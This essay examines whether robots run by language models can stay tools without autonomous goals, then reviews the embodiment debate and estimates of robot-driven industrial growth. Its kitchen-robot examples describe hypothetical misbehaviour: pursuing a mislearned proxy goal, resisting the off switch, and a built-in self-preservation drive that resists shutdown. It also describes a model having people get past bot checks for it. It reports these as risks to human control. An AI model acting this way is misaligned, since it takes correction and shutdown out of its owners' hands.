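# Whether AI systems with physical bodies can be restricted to tool use without autonomous goals

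## What it would mean for a robot to be only a tool

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or vehicle. For decades engineers got reliable work out of robots by programming each task in advance and arranging the surroundings to suit it, as on a factory assembly line. Language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and now usually images, have begun to change this. A person can tell a robot in ordinary words what to do, and a model works out the steps and, in some designs, the movements. Whether people can restrict such a machine to purposes they choose depends a good deal on how one defines a goal, a tool and an agent.

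A *goal* is an outcome that a system's actions tend towards, and towards which the system corrects when something gets in the way. A thermostat has a goal in this sense; wishes and feelings do not come into it. An *assigned goal* is one that a person gave the system. An *autonomous goal* is one that the system pursues although nobody assigned it. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and a *tool* is a system whose goals all come from people. *Restriction to tool use*, then, is an arrangement in which people set every goal a system pursues and can change or end it at any time. (Programmers also say "tool use" when a language model calls a calculator or a search engine, which is a different matter.)

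Under some definitions of agency, a machine can be both a tool and an agent. In *Autonomy*, a paper on the theory of software agents, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe count anything that serves another agent's goals or has purposes of its own as an agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its operators need to specify less about how it should reach a goal, when it affects the world more directly, when it behaves more as if aimed at a measurable objective, and when it plans further ahead. Older proposals for "tool AI" instead distinguished tools from agents by having the machine advise while people acted.

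### Four decisions in clearing a table

After dinner, someone tells a kitchen robot with two arms and a camera to "clear the table," then goes to sit down. Clearing the table requires four decisions.

| Decision | In the kitchen | Who or what takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The table should be clear | The person |
| Plan | Plates first, then glasses, then napkins into the bin | The planner, often a language model |
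| Movement | Reach in from the left, grip the plate by its rim, lift it over the glass | The control policy, a trained network or program that turns sensor readings and commands into movements |
| Motor command | Turn the elbow joint two degrees, close the gripper | The control policy or a simpler controller beneath it |

The person has kept the goal and handed over the rest. Robots that work this way exist. *π0* (2024), which introduced a general-purpose model for controlling robots, describes a planner that turns "bus the table" into steps such as "pick up the napkin" and "throw the napkin into the trash". Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, set out the whole chain. Their planner receives the camera images and the person's words and writes out one short command, such as "grasp the cup". A second network, a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes that command, the images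 and the current positions of the joints, and produces the next short run of movements. The planner runs about once a second, or immediately when the person speaks, and the VLA runs more often. In simplified notation the two parts are:

- p_hi(command | images, instruction)
- p_lo(movements | images, command, joint positions)

The person's instruction appears only in the first line. The network that moves the arms receives only the planner's interpretation of that instruction, so if the planner drifts from the assigned goal, the arms' movements will too.

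At the bottom of the chain, the output is numbers. The control policy in *HSC-VLA* (2026), a design for two-armed robots, outputs fourteen at each step: a small position change for each of the six joints in each arm, and a setting for each gripper. Designers divide the lower levels of the chain differently. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a technical report on an OpenAI language model, describes a humanoid robot in which the slow language model works alongside a separate fast controller for walking and balance. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) uses the term "direct control" for a setup in which one language model looks at the scene and outputs each action itself, handling both planning and movement.

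The person does not fully determine even the goal, because an instruction rarely settles everything. "Clear the table" doesn't specify whether to take a half-full glass, or the plate of a guest who has gone to answer the phone. Embodied Agent Interface, a test of language models that *Embodied First Exam* summarises, treats interpreting the goal as a separate task from breaking it into subgoals and putting actions in order. The person stays in charge by being able to correct the interpretation. The user of Shi and colleagues' robot can interrupt at any moment with "that's not trash" or "leave it alone", or can change the task altogether. But the correction reaches the robot as more text for the planner to interpret. A switch that cuts power to the motors works without any interpretation, and either control can fail while the other still works.

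A robot's direct user can also be a language model rather than a person. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes language models that use robots as they already use calculators and web search, with Anthropic's model Claude as the "puppeteer" of a robot body. Such a robot is a tool, but it is the model's tool first. Whether it is also the person's tool depends on the model's goals, so a restriction that covers only the robot is too narrow.

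### Autonomy and autonomous goals

Roboticists mostly use "autonomous" to describe how a robot plans, moves and controls its motors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy in its robotics vocabulary as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The word "intended" implies that someone other than the robot sets the goal. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025), a review of 70 studies, likewise classes a robot as fully autonomous even if a person told it to fetch food or clean up, as long as the robot performed every action without help. By that standard, the kitchen robot can be fully autonomous without having any autonomous goals.

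Philosophers define autonomy more strictly than engineers do. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, points out that engineers take a fixed purpose for granted. A driverless car, for example, should get from one place to another safely and efficiently, and "autonomous" concerns only whether it does this by itself. In philosophy, following Kant, the word means giving oneself the law, or deciding one's own goal or principle of action. Researchers on software agents have distinguished the two ideas since Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separated executive autonomy (over means) from motivational autonomy (over goals). *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes much the same distinction with the terms "self-sufficiency" and "self-directedness". Luck and colleagues add that a designer can increase or reduce a system's independence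 by degrees, whereas, in theory at least, a system either generates its own goals or does not.

Much current work treats operating without outside control and setting one's own goals as the same thing, or measures only one of them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) combines freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals and means into one capacity. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) rates autonomy by how far designers intended an agent to operate without its user, regardless of where its goals come from. Either kind of label could apply to both the obedient kitchen robot and one that sets its own goals. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which covers medical robots, recommends reporting a robot's abilities separately from who sets its goals, approves high-risk actions and can override the system. That advice seems sound for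 robots outside medicine too.

Restricting a robot to tool use requires that people set its goals and keep the power to withdraw them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether they act under a mandate, which is an authorization to act on a person's behalf that the person can revoke. An agent with a mandate has delegated agency, while one without a mandate is autonomous "even if its goals originally came from outside". Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot tells it to keep the table clear, then goes abroad and leaves nobody any way to cancel the order. On Ferreira's account, the robot is now autonomous, even though a person gave it the goal.

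### Where an autonomous goal can come from

Designers may build an autonomous goal into a robot. Luck and colleagues distinguish a motivation, such as greed, from a goal it may produce, such as robbing a bank. They cite an earlier proposal to give robots motivations, including a "hunger" for battery charge. A kitchen robot with this drive would put the plates down halfway through a job and go to its charger, even though nobody in the kitchen had told it to. Some research systems go further and leave the choice of task to a model. *Embodied First Exam* describes AutoRT, in which AI models generate tasks for a fleet of robots and assign them. In SOAR, models generate practice tasks, which the system then carries out without a person. A kitchen robot designed this way might spend the night stacking bowls because a model had selected that task for practice. Goals of this kind are probably the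 easiest to govern, since the designers know about them and can give the owner a setting that turns them off.

Training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. Suppose engineers want a tidy kitchen, so they reward the kitchen robot whenever a camera above the table shows a bare surface. The network may learn to pursue bare surfaces instead, and for months the two goals call for the same actions. Then one evening there are flowers on the table, and the robot puts them in the bin. Unlike a clumsy robot that drops a glass and so fails at its assigned goal, this robot has succeeded at a different goal, and it will bin the flowers again if somebody puts them back. Engineers cannot yet reliably identify such a goal by inspecting the network, so they may discover it only when the learned goal and the intended one call for different actions.

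The remaining source is planning itself. An *instrumental goal* is one that a system adopts because it helps to reach another, and every plan consists of them: "pick up the napkin" serves "clear the table". Calling every such step an autonomous goal would be pedantic, and a robot that needed approval for each one would be of little use. A reasonable test is whether the person who gave the order would accept the step as part of the job, and whether the robot drops the step as soon as that person calls the job off. Suppose a child keeps putting toys on the table. The planner might have the robot hold the kitchen door shut, or back away when the owner reaches for the off switch, because it can't clear the table without power. Nobody assigned "keep the child out" or "stay switched on", but both can follow from an ordinary request if the planner looks far enough ahead and gives too little weight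 to everything else the owner cares about.

The predominant view among writers on long-term AI risk is that a system would not rationally replace its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. It would have to judge the change by its current goal, and by that standard a future with a different goal looks like a loss. Totschnig thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to change its final goal. He claims only that nobody can rule this out, not that anyone could build such a system today. Both views pose a problem for restricting robots to tool use, because a capable robot that has acquired the bare-table goal has a reason to resist correction if the predominant view is right, and a well-chosen goal may not last if Totschnig is.

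### Why a robot cannot leave the acting to people

When someone asks a chatbot how to clear a table, it lists steps and the person carries out the sensible ones, so the person can catch mistakes before they have any effect. This holds only for a program that only answers; a language model that can send e-mail or run code already acts. A robot that left all action to people couldn't clear the table. ISO's definition of a robot requires "a degree of autonomy" in moving about, handling things or positioning them. ISO classes a manipulator that a person controls from a distance only as a "robotic device". The draft of a new edition, ISO (2025), keeps this distinction.

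People also can't approve every correction a robot makes, because some have to happen too quickly. When a plate begins to slip, the grip has to tighten within a fraction of a second, so the control policy acts, senses the result and corrects many times a second, which engineers call closed-loop control. Slow deliberation is also a problem because, as *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes, the world keeps changing while a model reasons, and its view of the scene can be out of date before it acts. A person can check a written answer before acting on it, but by the time they see that a robot has dropped a glass, the glass is already broken. A person can control the arms remotely, which is called teleoperation, but then that person is doing much of the work.

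### Two questions and the pressure that links them

Whether a physical body makes an AI system more capable bears on whether people can hold it to the goals they give it, because both affect what people have reason to build. If bodies add capability, companies and armies will want embodied systems, and if restriction to tool use takes capability away, the same buyers will want it loosened. The loss depends on which decisions people keep. If they choose only the goal, the robot may lose no more than some idle time between requests. If they approve every plan, it has to wait for them, and if they control every movement, each robot can require its own worker. In some settings, even choosing only the goal can hold back development. *Embodied First Exam* reports the argument that robot data are far scarcer than the internet data behind vision-language models, and a laboratory that lets a model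 choose its robots' practice tasks can presumably collect more data than one in which a person must think up each task. Caution would sacrifice little if either the gain from bodies or the loss from restriction turned out to be small, but it would be hard to maintain if both were large.

That case matters for catastrophic risk, meaning harm to whole societies or to humanity. One robot that bins the flowers is a nuisance. But Isola argues that a language model running in the cloud could soon control any robot with an internet connection, in some cases after only a software update, and warns that hackers might exploit the same link. The same faulty goal could then appear in very many machines at once. An AI system without a body depends on people to run power stations, repair servers and carry things, and people can refuse. A system with an autonomous goal and enough machines under its control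 would depend on them much less, and it could have an instrumental reason to stop them from interfering. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) advises against full autonomy as a general aim because the principal, the person or organization for whom the system acts, would lose control. The robots' abilities still limit this risk. Isola judges that robots controlled by language models perform far worse than dedicated systems, though he suspects that the remaining obstacles, including slowness and unreliability, can be overcome.

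## The claim that AI needs a body to become more capable

A body lets an AI system do physical work, such as lifting a plate. A further, disputed claim, usually called the embodiment thesis, is that an AI system must sense and act in the physical world, or in something much like it, before it can understand and reason as well as people do. If the thesis is right, developers who want the most capable AI will eventually have to give it a body, even if nobody wants it to do physical work.

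### Words that lead only to other words

Much of the debate goes back to Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as code-breakers have with ancient scripts, because they know what the world is like and roughly what people write about. A learner with no first language would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in the second learner's position. It combines symbols by rules that refer only to their shapes, and any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it. *Grounding* is the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for, and the symbol grounding problem is how a system could have such links itself, without relying on its readers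 to supply them.

In Harnad's own solution, a system first forms copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on an eye, and can compare them to judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has grounded some names this way, it can learn others by description. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes and recognize the first zebra it meets.

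Little in Harnad's scheme requires arms or legs, although he refers to a history of interacting with objects. A camera and plenty of examples might be enough, and he considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the features. He was criticizing programs that only manipulate symbols, so his paper gives weaker support to the claim that AI needs a body than its prominence in the debate suggests.

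In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Brooks argued that reasoning is fairly simple once the ability to sense and act is in place. He noted that animals that could move about and stay alive took a very long time to evolve, whereas language and expert reasoning followed in a comparatively short time. He concluded that AI researchers should have started with sensing and action instead of reasoning. He built robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer prevented collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central model of the room because it could sense the room directly whenever it needed to.

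This design makes the robot hard to instruct, because its purposes are implicit in its layers and no part of it stores a goal that a person could read or replace. To have it clear a table, somebody would have to build a table-clearing layer. Modern robots that use a language model as a planner don't have this feature of Brooks's approach, so they are easier to instruct.

### A body as a condition of general intelligence

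By 2023 language models were passing law exams, and some researchers thought these models alone could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) accept that AI can reach human level at particular intellectual tasks without a body, but argue that general intelligence cannot emerge without one.

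One reason they give is that language is an interpretation of the world and leaves most of it out. For example, whether someone may eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. Even if the only question is ripeness, they argue, any explanation ultimately relies on other people having safely eaten bananas of that shade. Another reason is that a plan depends on the body that will carry it out. A route that suits a child-sized robot may be impossible for one the size of a truck, because the ceiling is too low or the floor can't bear the weight.

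The banana example shows that somebody had to eat bananas, but a person who has never tasted a poisonous mushroom can still learn from a book to leave it alone. The route example is stronger, because a planner that doesn't account for headroom will produce bad plans. But it shows only that the planner needs accurate facts about a body, and engineers can supply many of those as data.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so experts will have to agree that a system has reached it. They expect most careful researchers to want to see an AI system control a robot for a long period in uncontrolled, real-world settings. They may be right, and that would be a reason to build robots for the demonstration. But it isn't evidence that general abilities depend on a body, because a system could have them before anybody connected it to a robot.

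In *Position* (2024), a call for embodied AI, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, researchers at the technology company Huawei, name four things that an intelligent agent needs: perception, action, memory and learning. They argue that language models fall short because developers train them on fixed collections of data, after which the models no longer learn from what happens to them. Their most vivid evidence is a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another received the same visual input passively. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. The experiment is weaker evidence about neural networks than about kittens because, as Paolo and colleagues themselves stress, neural networks learn very differently from people and animals.

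Their definition of embodiment is also very broad. It covers anything that perceives its environment, acts on it, learns from it and adapts, and their example is an intelligent router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network. Tan and Jaiswal likewise include virtual environments in their definition, although their proposed demonstration takes place in the real world. The claim that AI needs embodiment in this broad sense is much easier to defend than the claim that it needs a robot body, but it gives no reason to build robots.

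### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept Harnad's problem but deny that solving it requires a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as tying symbols consistently and causally to things outside the symbols. Those things may be digital.

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what comes next, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
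2. Motivation requires ranking some states as better than others with regard to a goal. A system that only predicts has no such ranking, so the values must come from something outside its symbols. This takes grounding.
3. Prediction doesn't take even that. Language models predict text extremely well from the statistics of text.
4. To understand cause and effect, an agent must act and see what changes. Its environment needs consistent rules, but it can be a digital one.
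5. Learning from experience requires a way to value states, which again takes grounding, and a way to move towards the better ones. Programs without bodies have done this by trial and error, and have surpassed people at chess and Go.

An agent without a body can therefore have all four properties, and so can be intelligent. Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with a language model that lives on a server, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money online within a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns and expands whatever earns the most. A cooperative person sets its goals and, at the model's request, transfers money, verifies identities and gets past checks for automated visitors. The model therefore still relies on a human body for the steps that need one, and the person who sets its goals also follows its instructions on how to reach them.

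Ma and Narayanan's argument depends heavily on its first premise. They chose their four properties to satisfy five existing definitions of intelligence, one of which, by Legg and Hutter, refers to achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". But when they consider the objection that a program without a body would lack physical intuition, they describe intelligence as mastery over one's environment and say that an agent in a digital environment doesn't need such intuition. This reduces the wide range to a single environment. If the range includes kitchens, an agent that can't judge whether a glass will tip over is missing something. Tan and Jaiswal assume from the start that AGI means AGI in the human world, with gravity and cups that break, and their conclusion depends just as heavily on that assumption. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other readings of their terms could lead to other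 conclusions.

The definitions do not settle everything, since the two sides also differ over how much of the physical world data can capture. One objection to Ma and Narayanan is that digital signals are too poor a substitute for reality. They answer with the sampling theorem, by which measurements taken at discrete moments can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they come often enough:

- sampling rate > 2 × highest frequency in the signal

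Recording sound up to 20,000 cycles a second takes more than 40,000 measurements a second, a rate any music player can handle, so digital records can in principle be fine enough. But nobody has recorded the forces on people's fingertips on anything like the scale at which people have recorded their words.

Ma and Narayanan expect that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is so hard to build. They also concede that physical experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, even if a program could in theory get it from enough video. For a company deciding what to build, a hopelessly inefficient method is little better than an impossible one, so people who think AI needs a body and people who don't give similar practical advice about physical skills. The two sides still disagree about whether a body would improve an AI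 system at anything else.

### What models without bodies can and cannot do

Language models have improved greatly since Tan and Jaiswal pointed to their poor common sense. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That result is evidence against the view that abstract reasoning has to grow out of bodily experience, but not against Tan and Jaiswal, who had already set particular intellectual feats aside.

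ARC-AGI-3 is a more relevant test. It consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, in which a player has to try things, see what changes and work out the aim. People can solve all of them. According to revised figures in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best leading model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. By September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it as it works.

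Here a model learned a good deal about what its actions do by trying them, without a robot. This is close to what defenders of the embodiment thesis said language models lacked. They can reply that the puzzles are a virtual environment in which the model perceives and acts, and that this counts as embodiment. Perhaps it does under the broad definitions, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that the necessary "body" can be a program on a server, as Ma and Narayanan say.

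AI models have done less well with space and movement. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) showed models a picture of about a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human figure. People recognise the figure at once, but Google's Gemini 2.0 described a constellation. Later versions recognised the figure when it was upright, but all three models in that comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues also cite poor results on three sets of tests of spatial reasoning and of what one can do with objects. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well pass the dot test, but in 2026 Isola still judged that language models control robots far worse than dedicated systems do.

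In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel predicts that such weaknesses will persist. He argues that joining separate networks for text, images and sound will not produce a system that can plan movements or coordinate with people, and that developers should start from interaction with an environment instead. The failures so far are roughly where he would expect them, but they are also where training data are scarcest, so we can't tell from them whether the models need bodies or only better records of what bodies do.

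### Whether robots and general models teach each other

One way to separate these explanations is to train a model on both robot data and ordinary data and see which abilities improve. Google researchers did an early version of this in *PaLM-E* (Driess et al., 2023), training a language model jointly on text, images and data from several kinds of robot. Joint training produced better planning of robot tasks than training on data from one kind of task alone, so general knowledge helped the robots.

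After training on images and robot data, the smallest version of PaLM-E lost about 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest version, with 562 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), lost about 4%. A big enough model could therefore learn from robot data and keep most of its language ability, but this doesn't show that learning to move blocks made it better at reasoning.

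Later results fit the same pattern. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a household robot model, the successor to π0. Most of its early training examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other robots and the web. When the developers left out the web data, the robot became worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object. Kadambi and colleagues report that robots using Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Gemini with added spatial reasoning abilities, completed tasks without prior examples about twice as often as robots using the ordinary Gemini 2.0. Training about the physical world did improve a general model in this case, but the reported improvement was in physical tasks.

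To support the embodiment thesis, an experiment would have to compare two models that differ only in that one had learned from a robot, and show that this model did better at something with no obvious physical content, such as law or algebra. None of the experiments above made that comparison. For now, the evidence that general models improve robots is much stronger than the evidence that learning from robots improves general models. On this evidence, a laboratory that wants a model to be better at mathematics has little reason to give it a body.

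### Machines with needs of their own

Animals must keep their temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits or die. This regulation is called *homeostasis*, and some neuroscientists think it is the most important part of embodiment that AI lacks. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, observe that researchers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but fail to ask whose goals. They propose that an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation. They suggest that having to regulate something like a bodily state would give a machine a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour, and would help it work in varied surroundings.

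Paolo and colleagues similarly argue that their agents "ought to prioritize their continued existence" and their ties to people, and that this would teach them the value of truth. They seem to think that a system with nothing at stake has no reason to care whether its output is correct.

Kadambi and colleagues, including Damasio, published the fullest recent version of the idea in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. They distinguish external embodiment (interaction with the world) from internal embodiment (a lasting model of the system's own internal state). For a robot, that state might include its energy level and the temperature of its parts. They expect internal embodiment to make AI more capable and safer.

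Their evidence on capability is modest. In small studies, networks became more efficient when they had to predict their own internal representations while classifying images. That supports giving a system a model of itself, but a network can predict its own state without preferring one state over another. They say nobody has yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to the large models that handle text and images.

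On safety, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, a university news release (McNulty, 2026), reports Kadambi's view that current systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas an animal's need to stay stable and estimate risks restrains what it does. Internal disincentives aren't enough to make an agent safe, since a hungry bear has them and is still dangerous. The more interesting part of the proposal is to link the internal states of different agents, so that one agent's distress disturbs the other. Kadambi and colleagues cite simulated agents, trained by reward, that helped each other only when their states were linked in this way. A kitchen robot whose own stability depended on its owner's comfort would have a standing reason to help. It might also have a reason to keep the owner from doing anything uncomfortable, such as going out in the rain, and results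 from small simulated agents are weak evidence about which reason would prevail.

For restriction to tool use, the difficulty appears in one of the tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose. An agent has internal variables, such as energy and temperature, that rise and fall. To do well it must keep them stable by resting or looking for "food", even when this conflicts with the task it has been set. Like the robot with a built-in "hunger" for battery charge, a kitchen robot that passed would sometimes abandon the plates *because* it was working as designed. One can write the trade-off in simplified form:

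- value of an action = progress on the assigned task − λ × distance of the internal state from its target

Here λ is the weight that designers give to the robot's own condition. At zero, the robot ignores its condition except where the task depends on it. If λ is high enough, the robot abandons the task to look after itself. If the designers also treat loss of power as a very large departure from the target, the robot also has a reason to avoid being switched off. People can't solve this by giving the robot another goal, because the goal of maintaining its own condition would compete with that one too.

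A drive to maintain itself is therefore an autonomous goal, and the one least compatible with a machine's being a tool. Most unwanted goals interfere with a few requests, but this one gives the machine a reason to resist correction or shutdown during any task. If a machine aims to stay on only so that it can finish a task, that reason disappears when someone cancels the task, whereas a built-in drive would remain.

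Ma and Narayanan give reasons to think this is avoidable, though defenders of the idea might accept it as necessary for intelligence. They describe survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing world, and argue that intelligence evolved because the goal was difficult. If so, some other difficult goal should serve as well, and people could assign it. They also consider the ability to create new goals a human trait, not a requirement of intelligence. In their view, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. This part of their argument matters more for controlling robots than their conclusion about bodies, because it implies that people could give a machine a body, and all the capability that comes with it, without giving it purposes of its own.

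A middle course is to let a robot measure its condition without wanting anything. It can track its battery and return to the charger at 15% under a rule set by its owner, who can suspend the rule if a pan catches fire. This probably covers the more practical benefits that McNulty lists, such as delaying an answer or seeking more information when a system is uncertain. It would not satisfy Man and Damasio, who want machines that have something at stake. Designers could instead build in a real drive that people can overrule at any moment. The robot would still meet the definition of a tool, but it is unclear whether a drive that people can overrule would provide the benefits its advocates hope for.

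### China's embodied path to general intelligence

The claim that AI needs a body to become more capable has its most powerful supporters in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces official support to at least May 2023, when Beijing's city government, in a plan for general AI, named embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore. In October 2024 China's national library of standards issued a guide to grading embodied systems in which the final grade is AGI. The premier's annual government work report included embodied intelligence for the first time in March 2025, and that October a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee selected it for faster development.

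Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and a local industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Project guidelines that the industry ministry issued in July 2024 come close to the ideas of Man and Damasio. They refer to moving intelligence from artificial circuits to "life-intrinsic closed loops", which Hannas and colleagues explain as feedback for adaptation and self-regulation.

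Leading Chinese scientists have endorsed the approach, but in different senses. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names it as one of three paths to AGI, alongside brain emulation and large models trained on data. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain. Huang's and Pu's positions are compatible with much of what American laboratories are doing. Chinese usage of "embodied", like that in Paolo and colleagues' paper, covers simulations as well as physical machines.

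Hannas and colleagues take all this as evidence of a sustained national effort, and recommend that the United States and its allies consider approaches to AGI beyond larger language models. The evidence for the effort is strong, but it is much weaker support for the claim that AI needs a body to become more capable. Officials and scientists can agree on an idea and still be wrong, and the study relies on quotes from a sample of prominent supporters, not a survey. The number of academic papers it counts is also small. Tsinghua University comes first with 43 in a search that covers January 2022 to September 2025. Hannas and colleagues themselves say that a body will not lead automatically to AGI, and that it is hard to determine how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce more useful robots.

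The Chinese government may be satisfied with more useful robots, even if they don't lead to AGI. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a report for the German research institute MERICS, list economic growth and greater economic and military power among the benefits that Chinese policymakers see, and add AGI only as a possibility. They also describe a growing labour shortage and rising wages. A government with those concerns would want capable robots even if Ma and Narayanan were right about everything.

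## Robots that build more robots: the argument from industrial growth

A government short of workers wants robots for their labor, whether or not having a body improves an AI system's reasoning. That labor could come to include making chips, power plants and more robots. Manufacturers today can order more machines, but they still need people to run them, so a shortage of workers limits production. If machines did all the work of making machines, that limit would disappear, and each round of growth could supply the means for a larger one. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, estimates how fast this growth could be. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

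### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect such growth to begin only after AI has started to automate intellectual work, and to be slower than improvement in AI itself. Intellectual work leaves far more data to learn from than physical work does. A company with a powerful new model can also run millions of copies at once, whereas millions of robots would take years to build.

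In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch what they do, advise each of them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. This estimate is probably too high. The first two factors are based on how far the best workers and firms are ahead of the average, but the best firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers, so multiplying the factors counts some of the gain twice. The additional workers would also need more equipment, such as cranes, to be as productive as the existing ones.

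In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole can reproduce even though no single robot copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could at first double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Growth would then accelerate, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. They expect between one and five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles, judging by the record of other industries.

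The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use them to guess how fast such machines could multiply at most. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This is by far the most speculative part. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but they can't be instructed to do industrial work such as building a power station.

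### Where the one-year estimate comes from

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two methods compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they added that year. If everything they made had been more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

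The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. Suppose it works three times as many hours as a labourer on $40,000 a year, and is twice as productive per hour:

- value of a year's work = $40,000 × 6 = $240,000
- time to repay a $100,000 robot = 100,000 ÷ 240,000 years ≈ 5 months

New factories and hurried construction would lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management would bring it back to about one year. Both methods assume that AI can already operate robots as well as people operate their own bodies. The estimate is also inconsistent, since Davidson and Hadshar at one point put the first doublings at "a few years".

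Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from much more detailed data. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With those and figures for equipment, he can calculate the fastest rate, g, at which an economy without human workers could expand if it reinvested everything. In simplified form, every good has to satisfy:

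- output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × existing stock

In Binder's longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the growth rate g is about 0.79 a year with factories running at emergency levels, so output doubles in ln 2 ÷ g, or a little under eleven months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, output still doubles in just over two years, even at today's operating hours. These estimates assume American production methods of 2017. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he lets the methods adapt to robot labour, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

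The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their factory method. Binder's growth rates also apply to an economy already devoted to making machines, unlike today's. Starting from today's economy, he expects overall production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four.

### From 100,000 robots a year to a billion

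Humanoid robots are only one kind of machine such an economy would use, but their numbers show how small the starting point is. In October 2026, Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry, said China had produced more than 40,000 by the end of June and should exceed 100,000 for the year (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). The head of a Chinese industry body said China's shipments in the first half also exceeded 40,000, or 97% of the world total (China Economic Net, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

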